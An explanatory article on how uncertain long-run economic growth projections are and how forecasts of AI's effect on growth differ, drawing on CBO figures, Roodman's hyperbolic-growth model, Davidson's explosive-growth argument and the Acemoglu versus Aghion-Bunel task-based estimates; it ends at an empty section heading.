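# Uncertainty in Long-Run Growth Projections and Forecasts of AI-Driven Economic Growth

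## What a growth projection assumes and how small differences compound

A long-run growth projection estimates how fast an economy's output will rise over ten years or more. Governments rely on these projections to set budgets, taxes and pensions. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made them unusually hard to agree on. Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth range from less than 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

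In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic estimates for the US Congress, projects that the US economy will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year after inflation from 2027 to 2036. AI supplies about 0.1 percentage point of that growth, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Fortune (2026) reported the estimate as a cumulative effect, with AI making US output 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would otherwise have been. The two figures are consistent, because 0.1 percentage point a year adds up to 1 percent over ten years.

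### Published forecasts of AI's effect

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025 and lists the "annual excess growth" for each, meaning growth on top of what would have happened without AI. The lowest figure, 0.07 percentage points, comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and refers to total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD also published estimates below one point. Goldman Sachs expected 1.5 points of extra growth in labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is listed at 2.5 points, and *Machines of mind* (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023) is listed at 2.8.

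The two largest entries do not really belong under Cunningham's heading. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes an economy in which machines become able to do every human task within 20 years. The 18 percent in Cunningham's list is that economy's total growth rate, which Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, presents as the steady rate it eventually reaches. This is a scenario that follows from an assumption, and it has no probability attached. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, simulates the world economy under settings that users choose. Cunningham reports that with the default settings, world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035. This is also total growth, compared with a recent average of about 3 percent. Ege Erdil, the lead author, said that he did not personally predict average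 growth of 30 percent in the United States over the next ten years.

Mistaking total growth for added growth causes a large error. If someone reads a forecast of 18 percent total growth as 18 points added to a 2 percent baseline, they will project 20 percent growth, and after 25 years their projected economy will be about 50 percent larger than the one forecast. In Cowen (2025), *My excellent Conversation with Jack Clark*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, how fast the US economy would be growing in ten years. Clark gave total growth rates of 3 percent in his low case and about 5 percent in his high case, which are 0.8 and about 2.8 points above the 2.2 percent that Cowen gave as the current average.

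| Forecaster | Percent or points a year | Period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Ten years | Added TFP growth, US |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | To 2035 | Added productivity and GDP growth, US |
| IMF | 0.2 | Five years | Added productivity growth, Europe |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 | Ten years | Added TFP growth, US |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Ten years after widespread adoption | Added labour productivity growth, US |
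| BIS | 2.5 | Ten years | Added output growth |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | First ten years | Added productivity growth |
| Clark, in Cowen | 3 to 5 | About 2035 | Total growth, US |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | After full automation | Total growth in one scenario |
| Epoch AI | 30 | By 2035 | Total growth of world output, default settings |

A single forecaster's estimates can fall at two places in the range. Besides its 1.5 points for US labour productivity, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would raise world output by 7 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers included the 7 percent figure in its own compilation, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). Most entries there are estimates of how much larger AI will eventually make the economy, and they range from about 1 percent to 45 percent. The table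 lists 45 percent twice, once as a total gain over ten years and once as an annual growth rate, for a hypothetical economy in which AI does all human work.

The fourteen forecasts are also not independent of one another, so together they provide much less evidence than fourteen separate estimates would. The BIS economists took their figure for AI's direct effect on productivity, 1.5 points a year, from earlier work, including the Goldman Sachs report and *Machines of mind*, and calculated what it would do to the rest of the economy. The IMF and the European Central Bank reused Acemoglu's method with European data.

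More recent estimates still vary widely. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates 5 to 58 percentage points of extra cumulative growth by 2030. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That figure is best taken as an illustration, because the article applies Epoch AI's global growth rate to the American economy.

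### Output, productivity and growth accounting

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, also defines it as the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, and a growth rate is normally the yearly percentage change in real GDP. Growth per person is roughly that rate minus population growth. The CBO expects the US population to grow by about 0.3 percent a year, so its projection of 1.8 percent growth for the whole economy is about 1.5 percent per person.

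Investment counts as output, so building a data centre raises GDP before the centre has made anyone more productive. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and suggested that this seemed to rule out the lowest forecasts. That investment does not rule out low forecasts of productivity, because a building boom is compatible with a small gain in total factor productivity ten years later.

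Growth accounting is the standard way to separate the two. It splits output growth into the part that comes from more labour, the part that comes from more capital (machines, buildings, software), and a remainder:

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L$$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth of output, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth of capital and labour, $\alpha$ is capital's share of total costs, and $g_A$, the remainder, is TFP growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the data for this calculation in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). In 2025 the output of private businesses outside farming grew 2.6 percent, their capital 2.7 percent and their labour 1.1 percent. Combined inputs grew 1.7 percent, which implies a weight on capital of about three eighths. So capital contributed about 1.0 percentage point of output growth and labour about 0.7. The rounded numbers leave 0.9 points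 for TFP, while the BLS, using unrounded numbers, reports 0.8.

Long-run forecasts depend heavily on total factor productivity (TFP) because capital has diminishing returns. A tenth computer helps an office of five people less than the first did. The IMF's *How can economies do more with less?* (2024) concludes, as Robert Solow did in 1957, that income per person can keep rising in the long run only if TFP does.

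TFP is also hard to forecast because nobody observes it directly. Hulten's history of the measure, *Total Factor Productivity*, calls it a "measure of our ignorance" and points to gains in product quality that the statistics miss. The Penn Wharton forecast leaves out these gains and new products as well. A TFP figure is also smaller than the corresponding labour productivity figure, because firms respond to better technology by buying more equipment, which raises output per hour further. The OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Comparing the OECD's TFP range with Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points of labour productivity growth therefore exaggerates the difference between the two forecasts.

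### Compounding, and the difference between a level and a growth rate

An economy that produces 100 units today will produce 164 after 25 years of 2 percent growth, 236 at 3.5 percent, 1,083 at 10 percent, and about 70,600 at 30 percent. The 1.5-point difference between the first two rates, which is the size of the Goldman Sachs estimate, makes the second economy 44 percent larger than the first after 25 years.

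Both of the higher rates appear in discussions of AI-driven growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* attributes a figure of something like 10 to 15 percent a year to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. The smaller differences between official forecasts also compound. The AEI notes that the US administration expects growth of 3.0 percent a year, while the CBO expects 1.8 percent. After ten years, the economy would be 12 percent larger at the administration's rate than at the CBO's.

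Compounding a growth rate over many years assumes that the rate lasts, but many gains from technology raise growth only for a time. A level effect makes the economy permanently larger but does not change its later growth rate. A growth effect permanently changes the rate, so the gap between the economy's new path and its old one widens every year. Suppose the economy would grow at 2 percent a year without AI. In one case, AI raises output by 10 percent, spread evenly over ten years, and then adds nothing more. In the other, it adds one percentage point to annual growth forever.

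| Years from now | No AI effect | One-time 10 percent gain | One extra point forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 25 | 164 | 180 | 209 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |

After ten years the two AI economies differ by about 0.2 percent, far too little to detect in GDP statistics. After 50 years, one is nearly 50 percent larger than the other. Most of the forecasts in Cunningham's list stop at ten years, when the two effects look most alike.

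Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek reach 2.8 points by combining a temporary increase in annual growth with a lasting one. They suppose that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and that such work accounts for about 60 percent of the economy. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 18 percent, or 1.8 points a year if it arrives over a decade. They then add one point a year, with no end date, for faster innovation. After the first decade only that one point remains, so it would be a mistake to extend the 2.8 points to mid-century.

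How much a gain adds to annual growth depends on how quickly it arrives as well as on its size. A 10 percent gain adds about 1.9 percentage points to annual growth if it arrives over five years, and about half a point if it takes twenty. Baily, Byrne and colleagues think that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, will raise the level of productivity, partly because it improves research itself, as the compound microscope did. But they are uncertain how much it will contribute to growth, because economies have usually been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies.

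### What makes a projection sensitive

Whether a gain in one kind of work spreads to the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the scarce one limits total output. Suppose output depends equally on two tasks and AI makes one of them a hundred times more plentiful. In the textbook formula, output rises tenfold if the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output slightly less than doubles, and no further progress on that one task can raise it past double its original level.

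Diminishing returns also slow growth, and AI might change that. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, machines can eventually do any task a worker can. An extra machine then needs no one to run it and adds as much output as the one before, so the economy can grow quickly just by reinvesting what it makes. Research also has diminishing returns, because each improvement tends to take more effort than the last.

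Feedback loops, in which a result becomes one of its own later inputs, work against these brakes. Epoch AI built its GATE model around one. Investment pays for computing power and for research on chips and software. AI then takes over more tasks, which raises output and, in turn, investment. The model slows this loop by making rapid expansion costly, but it leaves out limits on the supply and quality of data.

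Four things can change a projection substantially. The first is the assumed jump in productivity, which depends on how much AI improves each task and how many tasks it reaches. Feedback loops, including the one between investors' confidence and their spending, determine whether an early gain fades or compounds. Political, financial and natural shocks can divert an economy from its path however the technology develops. Firms and governments also respond strategically to growth by racing one another, regulating or restricting trade, and these responses change that growth.

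The easiest kind of uncertainty for a forecaster to handle is uncertainty about a parameter, a single number inside a model. For example, Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, reproduces OECD estimates of AI's effect on productivity in seven rich economies under slow, medium and fast adoption. The OECD can rerun its calculation at each speed and show how much the estimate changes.

Such a rerun doesn't help if the model has the wrong structure. Korinek and Suh show this by varying their own model. In the main version, technology improves only through automation, and full automation leads to steady growth of 18 percent. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, capital eventually stops accumulating and output levels off. When they instead let machines do research, growth accelerates without limit once automation has gone far enough. They consider both additions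 plausible but say a model with both is beyond the scope of their paper.

Growth models also leave out some events entirely. The CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that US growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent, a range 34 times as wide as the yearly boost it expects from AI. Its central projection reflects trade policy as of November 20, 2025, and laws and economic developments as of December 3. For the decade after that, CBO (2026) assumes that tax and spending laws will generally stay the same. However well the CBO has chosen its other numbers, the projection does not include a new tariff, a war or a banking crisis in 2029.

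## Forecasts to 2100 drawn from past growth

Forecasters cannot predict the wars, banking crises and inventions of the next 75 years, but they can allow for them by measuring how much growth has varied in the past. Their results depend on how far back they look. World output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, and researchers who extrapolate from recent records expect roughly the same rate until 2100, with a wide margin of error. But growth has accelerated enormously over the past twelve thousand years, and in an extrapolation from that longer history, output becomes infinite around 2047.

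### A forecast of about 2 percent a year

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, give a median estimate of 2.1 percent a year for growth in world output per person between 2010 and 2100. The standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that growth will average between 1.0 and 3.2 percent a year.

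Over 90 years, average income would grow to about 2.4 times its starting level at 1.0 percent a year, about 6.5 times at 2.1 percent, and about 17 times at 3.2 percent. People in 2100 would therefore be seven times as rich at the top of this range as at the bottom.

The researchers used both a survey and a statistical method. In the survey, they asked economists for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average growth per person. An economist who gives 0.8 percent as the 10th percentile, for example, sees a one-in-ten chance of growth below 0.8 percent. The researchers can sketch a probability curve from each economist's five answers and then combine the curves. They surveyed experts because good records cover only a short period and the forces behind growth may change, so an expert may know of something that past data do not reflect. But the experts have all studied the same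 history and may share the same mistakes.

The statistical method relies only on past growth rates. According to a University of Illinois press release, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), both methods showed much more uncertainty than climate researchers had assumed. This uncertainty matters for climate policy because a richer world tends to emit more carbon dioxide. The researchers found a more than 35 percent chance that concentrations would exceed those in the most severe scenario then available.

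### Allowing for drift in average growth

Long-run growth forecasts are uncertain largely because average growth can drift. World output per person grew by an average of 2.9 percent a year from 1951 to 1973 and 1.8 percent from 1974 to 2010, and nobody knows which period is the better guide. Yearly growth had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between 1951 and 2010. If it varied independently each year around a fixed average, good years would offset bad ones, and average growth over the next 90 years would be uncertain by only about 0.2 points. The estimate of 1.1 points is about five times that because the average can change.

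*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) presents a method designed for this problem. The method first removes short fluctuations by summarising the growth record as its average and a small number of slow waves, usually twelve. With 60 years of data, the slowest wave takes 120 years to complete a cycle and the fastest takes ten, and the 60 yearly numbers are reduced to 13. Müller and Watson accept this loss of information because short fluctuations, such as recessions, can be misleading about slow changes.

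They then allow for different amounts of drift, measured by a number $d$. When $d$ is 0, growth fluctuates around a fixed average. When $d$ is 1, growth wanders with no average to return to, so a slowdown this decade lowers the forecast for every later decade. For values in between, growth returns slowly to its average. The method gives a range of likely outcomes for each value of $d$. Thirteen numbers are too few to determine $d$, so Müller and Watson weight each value by how well it fits the data and average the results. They also widen their final intervals so that they are reliable under every kind of drift the model allows, not only on average.

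A committee of the US National Academies tried the method on two sets of data in *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), its report advising the government on estimating the cost of carbon emissions.

| Forecast of yearly growth per person, 2010 to 2100 | From world data since 1950 | From 25 countries since 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.14 percent | 1.37 percent |
| Standard deviation | 1.03 points | 1.02 points |
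| 5th percentile | 0.56 percent | −0.44 percent |
| 95th percentile | 3.59 percent | 2.78 percent |
| 99th percentile | 4.95 percent | 3.71 percent |

The forecast based on world data nearly matches that of Christensen and colleagues. Using the longer record lowers mean annual growth by nearly 0.8 percentage points, enough to halve projected income in 2100. It also implies a more than 5% chance that people will be poorer in 2100 than in 2010.

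The slower growth in the longer record seems to come from the years before 1950, although the committee attributes it to the 25 countries being more developed. In the committee's yearly figures, those countries grew by about 2.3 percent a year after 1950, slightly faster than the world as a whole. From 1871 to 1950, a period that includes two world wars and the Great Depression, they grew by only 1.3 percent a year. Choosing a starting year therefore means deciding whether a forecast for this century should include disasters on that scale.

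Adding more countries reduces the uncertainty only a little. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, modelled 113 countries together, using data from 1900 to 2017. Because countries' growth rates are related, data on one country help to predict growth in another. The resulting ranges were narrower than those for countries modelled separately, but still very wide at 100 years.

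None of these statistical ranges depends on a view about what causes growth. A new technology affects them only to the extent that earlier technologies affected past growth. Müller and Watson also assume that changes in the growth rate average out to zero over time, so growth can drift up or down but has no built-in tendency to accelerate. That assumption is reasonable for their example, American data since 1947. But the low probability of very fast growth in the table comes partly from the assumption, so it is weak evidence against explosive growth.

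### How earlier forecasts turned out

Christensen and colleagues did not test how well ranges like theirs would have worked in the past. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, did so for six simple models, three of them Müller and Watson's. Using only data for 1871 to 1918, they forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward one year and repeated the exercise until the data ran out. They did this for output per person in 17 countries and for nine other economic measures, such as inflation and interest rates.

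Each model produced a range that should have contained the true result 68 percent of the time. One of the simplest models did fairly well for measures that tend to return to an average, including growth in output per person. Half of its success rates fell between 61 and 80 percent for ten-year forecasts and between 53 and 78 percent for 25-year forecasts. The Müller and Watson version that allows for different amounts of drift did about as well. None of the six models gave reliable ranges for 50-year forecasts.

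Even this test is limited, because the period from 1919 to 2020 contains only two non-overlapping 50-year stretches. The failure at 50 years therefore rests on little independent evidence. A 90-year forecast is even harder to test, because the same records are too short to run a comparable test and then repeat it on separate years.

Individual economists have also made systematic errors. In 2006 and 2007, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry asked economists to forecast Japanese growth over the next ten years, assuming no major outside shocks. Morikawa, in *Most Long-Term Growth Forecasts by Economics Researchers Biased Upwards*, compared the 608 responses with the outcome. Even with 2008 and 2009 excluded because of the global financial crisis, the forecasts were too high by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year. The Japanese government did worse, predicting 2.2 percent when growth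 outside the crisis years was 1.3 percent. Specialists in macroeconomics and growth gave forecasts about 0.2 points higher than other respondents did.

Morikawa suggests the economists may have extrapolated from earlier, faster growth, or expected better economic policy than Japan got. His study covers one country and one decade, so it does not prove that long-term forecasts are usually too high, but it shows how large a shared error can be. If growth fell half a percentage point short of 2.1 percent for 90 years, income in 2100 would be about 36 percent lower than forecast.

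Simple extrapolation has sometimes worked very well. A constant-growth trend drawn through US output per person from 1880 to 1929 would have predicted the 1987 level to within about 5 percent, despite the Depression and the Second World War. But US growth turned out to be unusually steady, which a forecaster in 1929 could not have known.

### Output, people and ideas

The case for much faster growth starts from a much longer period. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence. When a society learned to produce more food, its population grew until the gain per person had mostly disappeared. The larger population then had more people who might think of something useful. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a plough or a field, so one discovery can raise output everywhere. Higher output then supported a still larger population, which produced more ideas and raised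 output again.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates this feedback loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, as a second copy of the economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, and would grow 49-fold in the third.

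Two earlier economists had tested versions of this idea. In 1993 Michael Kremer used population estimates going back a million years. He assumed that income per person had stayed near subsistence, so he treated population as a measure of output. He found that, up to 1960, the population growth rate rose in slightly more than direct proportion to population.

In 2000, Robin Hanson described world output as the sum of several processes, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast process that starts very small has little effect for thousands of years and then overtakes the others. On this view, growth has sped up suddenly a few times in history, mainly with toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson projected another such change, after which the economy would double in a matter of days. Estimates of its size and date are close to guesswork because there are so few earlier changes to learn from.

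Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single equation to total world output, which he estimated at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. Informally, the equation is:

$$\text{growth rate} = sY^{B} + \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is world output, and the constant $s$ reflects how much people invest and how productive that investment is. The number $B$ determines how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If $B$ is 0, size makes no difference. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the main part of the growth rate by 46 percent. The term $\delta$ covers steady losses, such as worn-out equipment and forgotten knowledge, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock.

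Shocks have lasting effects in this model because growth depends on the size of the economy. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and a lucky invention speeds it up. Roodman simulated alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one of them, but had not done so by 5000 CE in others. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. When the model started from the actual economy of 2019, however, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The probability that it would never happen was about 1 in $10^{69}$.

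That probability should not be taken literally because it assumes that the equation is correct, and Roodman points out that his simulations include no uncertainty about that. He also does not expect infinite output, since inventions take time to spread and production needs energy and materials. He takes the result to mean that growth could change drastically in either direction.

An older prediction of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

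### How the date moves when the assumptions change

The main part of Roodman's equation is simple enough to solve by hand. Without losses or shocks, the growth rate $g$ equals $sY^{B}$. When output grows at rate $g$, the growth rate itself grows at rate $B \times g$. If growth starts at $g_0$, then after $t$ years it is:

$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 - B g_0 t}$$

The denominator reaches zero after $1/(B g_0)$ years, when output becomes infinite. If growth starts at 3 percent, this takes 67 years when $B$ is 0.5 and 133 years when $B$ is 0.25.

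| $B$ | Growth rate after 30 years | Years until growth reaches 30 percent | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 percent | Never | Never |
| 0.25 | 3.9 percent | 120 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 percent | 60 | 67 |
| 1 | 30 percent | 30 | 33 |

Halving $B$ doubles the wait. For the two middle values, growth looks fairly ordinary for decades. After 30 years, growth with a $B$ of 0.25 differs from growth with a $B$ of 0 by less than one percentage point, which a few good or bad years could hide.

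The starting growth rate matters just as much, and it explains why Roodman's date of 2047 is so early. With his own $B$ of 0.55 and growth of 3 percent in 2019, output would become infinite in about 2080. For that to happen by 2047, the economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year. In Roodman's model, the slower growth is a random and temporary shortfall, after which growth should return to the faster path. If the slowdown is permanent, 2047 is much too early even if he is right about $B$.

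The date has also moved later as new data arrived. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. Because the date has receded almost as fast as time has passed, the forecast is probably missing something about the recent period.

### Poor data and falling birth rates

Ancient output figures are an obvious weakness. Roodman calculates them by multiplying rough population estimates by an assumed income per person, which is $400 a year for 10,000 BCE. The population estimates are not independent, because historians have often copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

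Errors in the ancient figures matter less than one might expect. When Roodman reduced the earliest values by almost two thirds, with smaller reductions for later ones, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he made the earliest values 2.7 times as large, it moved to 2043. Adding even older estimates, or using yearly data after 1950, gave dates between 2041 and 2060. These tests would not detect every possible error, since they shift all the old figures in the same direction. But errors are unlikely to remove the basic pattern, in which the economy took thousands of years to double in the distant past and about 19 years most recently.

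The more serious problem is that the model fits the past two centuries poorly. Roodman fitted it to the data before each date and compared the next figure with simulations from the model. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model allows for. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than expected. World output also rose about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, which, with a $B$ of 0.55, should have made growth roughly twelve times as fast. Yet output per person in the United States, long among the most advanced economies, has grown steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7 percent a year. An acceleration that large should have been visible there, even though one country's growth per person is not the same as total world growth.

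Falling birth rates are a plausible explanation. As people became richer, they had fewer children, and the average per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Higher output therefore stopped producing a larger population, which had been an essential part of the loop. When Roodman fitted his equation to population instead of output, the median date moved to 2175.

A commenter on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that the current slowdown in growth should not be puzzling, because Kremer's model worked until people stopped having more children as their incomes rose, and models of the early growth of anything tend to fail eventually. Roodman answers that output can still pay for research, equipment and education. Past slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, and he thinks it is hard to tell whether the current one is permanent or a pause lasting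 a century or so.

Roodman's own model can show how much the loss of population growth matters. In its illustrative version, a 1 percent rise in output eventually leads to 1 percent more capital, people and skills, and each of these increases raises output by 0.3 percent. The extra output also funds more research. Roodman estimates from US data for 1930 to 2015 that discoveries have become much harder to make, and his estimate implies that 1 percent more output eventually improves technology by only about 0.25 percent. Together, these effects raise output by about 1.15 percent. Because this is more than the initial 1 percent, growth accelerates, even though research has strongly diminishing returns.

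If population no longer responds to output, its share of 0.3 is removed and the total falls to 0.85. Each round of the loop is then smaller than the one before, and growth does not accelerate. These shares are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If research were more productive, the total could still exceed 1 without population growth. But under Roodman's estimate of how hard research has become, the fall in birth rates is enough to prevent explosive growth.

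### Could machines take the place of a growing population?

Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could restore the loop. For most of history, labour, capital and technology all increased when output rose. Then the change in birth rates broke the connection between output and labour, which can explain why growth per person in the most advanced economies has been roughly constant for 150 years. If AI systems could do the work that people do, higher output would again pay for more workers, in the form of machines. This would restore the missing 0.3 in the calculation above and bring the total back to 1.15.

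This argument does not depend on the date of 2047, and it explains the steady growth since the nineteenth century better than Roodman's single equation does. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year. He notes that the world economy would then double every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years since 1900. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he calculates that Roodman's equation gives a 50 percent chance of reaching that rate by 2043.

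The argument depends on machines replacing enough human work. In the same calculation, the total passes 1 only if machines take over more than half of labour's contribution. Even that threshold is optimistic, because the calculation assumes skills can keep expanding without more people. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that still need people could hold back output. Automated research would strengthen the loop further but could run into the same kind of bottleneck.

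Natural resources are another possible limit. In Roodman's example they account for a tenth of production, and output cannot increase them. If their share were more than a quarter, the total would fall below 1 even with machines doing all the work. Roodman also simulated an economy that uses up its resources as it grows. Output rose explosively, then collapsed almost to zero as the resources ran out. He hopes this is unrealistic, since his model leaves out the changes people would probably make to their behaviour before the collapse.

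The historical record cannot show whether machines will replace enough labour to accelerate growth, because no economy has yet had machines that could do most human work. It shows only that growth accelerated when more output could increase the number of people having ideas.

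## Estimates built from assumed productivity gains on tasks

Some economists start from individual tasks instead of extrapolating from past growth. They estimate how much AI lowers the cost of work such as answering a customer or writing a report, and add up the savings across the economy. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used this method to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by less than 1 percent over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) put different numbers into the formula from an earlier draft of that paper and got nearly 7 percent.

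### How to add up savings on tasks

Both estimates rely on Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to the theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, TFP rises by roughly that activity's share of total spending multiplied by the fall in its cost. If contract drafting accounts for 2 percent of spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2 percent.

The theorem leaves out knock-on effects, such as lawyers moving to other work once contracts take less time. This is reasonable for small changes in an efficient economy. People and machines there already work where they are most valuable, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing to the original saving.

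Acemoglu's version of the calculation has four inputs:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{exposed tasks} \times \text{share worth doing with AI} \times \text{labour cost saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

Acemoglu estimates that exposed tasks, those that AI could make much faster, account for about 20 percent of GDP. He bases this on ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of the tasks that language models could speed up. Firms will not find AI worthwhile for all of these tasks, so he multiplies by 23 percent. Maja Svanberg and colleagues calculated that figure for computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. It is the share of vision tasks AI could do for which US firms could use it profitably, at the costs of the time. On these assumptions, AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy within ten years.

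Acemoglu sets the labour cost saving at 27 percent, the average of the gains in two experiments, which were 40 percent for professionals doing writing tasks and 14 percent for customer service workers. Labour is only part of a task's cost, so he multiplies the saving by the last input, 53.5 percent. Multiplying all four inputs gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

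Aghion and Bunel use 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent. Their product is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year.

### Why the estimates differ by a factor of ten

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool with adjustable inputs, shows how far apart the two sets are.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20 percent | 60 percent | 3.0 |
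| Share of those tasks worth doing with AI | 23 percent | 50 percent | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | About 10 |

The share of tasks exposed to AI affects the estimate most. If Acemoglu had set that share at 60 percent and kept his other inputs, his estimated ten-year gain would have been 2.0 percent. If he had also raised the share of tasks worth doing with AI to 50 percent, the gain would have been 4.3 percent.

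Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who based their estimate on the abilities that jobs require. Studies that rate the tasks themselves give much lower figures, including 19.9 percent from Eloundou and colleagues and 18.5 percent, for advanced countries, from Pawel Gmyrek and colleagues. The higher figure also fits the formula poorly because it is not a share of GDP, which Aghion and Bunel acknowledge, though they assume the two are similar. Such a broad definition of exposure probably includes many tasks on which AI helps only a little, but they combine it with savings measured in experiments on tasks that suit AI well.

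Aghion and Bunel have a better argument about adoption, which is that keeping the share of exposed tasks for which AI is worthwhile at 23 percent for ten years amounts to assuming that AI will get no cheaper. They cite evidence that computing costs have fallen by 22 percent a year. In the projections by Svanberg and colleagues, a decline at that rate would raise the share to about half within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent. But both estimates still rely on computer vision, which may be a poor guide to systems that write text and code.

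The other two inputs contribute less. Aghion and Bunel raise the cost saving to 40 percent by including a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu left that experiment out because its task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel took their 57 percent for labour's share from Acemoglu's 2024 draft, so the two sides do not really disagree about it.

Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu, when they combine the lowest values they consider plausible, and 1.24 points when they combine the highest. They also estimate AI's effect from earlier technologies. US labour productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2 percent from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread. A similar boost from AI would add 0.8 points a year, and one like that from electricity in Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points.

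These historical figures measure labour productivity. A TFP gain of 0.68 points a year would correspond to roughly 1.1 points of labour productivity growth, so the two methods produce similar estimates. This agreement only weakly supports either method, because Aghion and Bunel chose two of the most successful technologies of the past century for the comparison.

### One step of a fixed size

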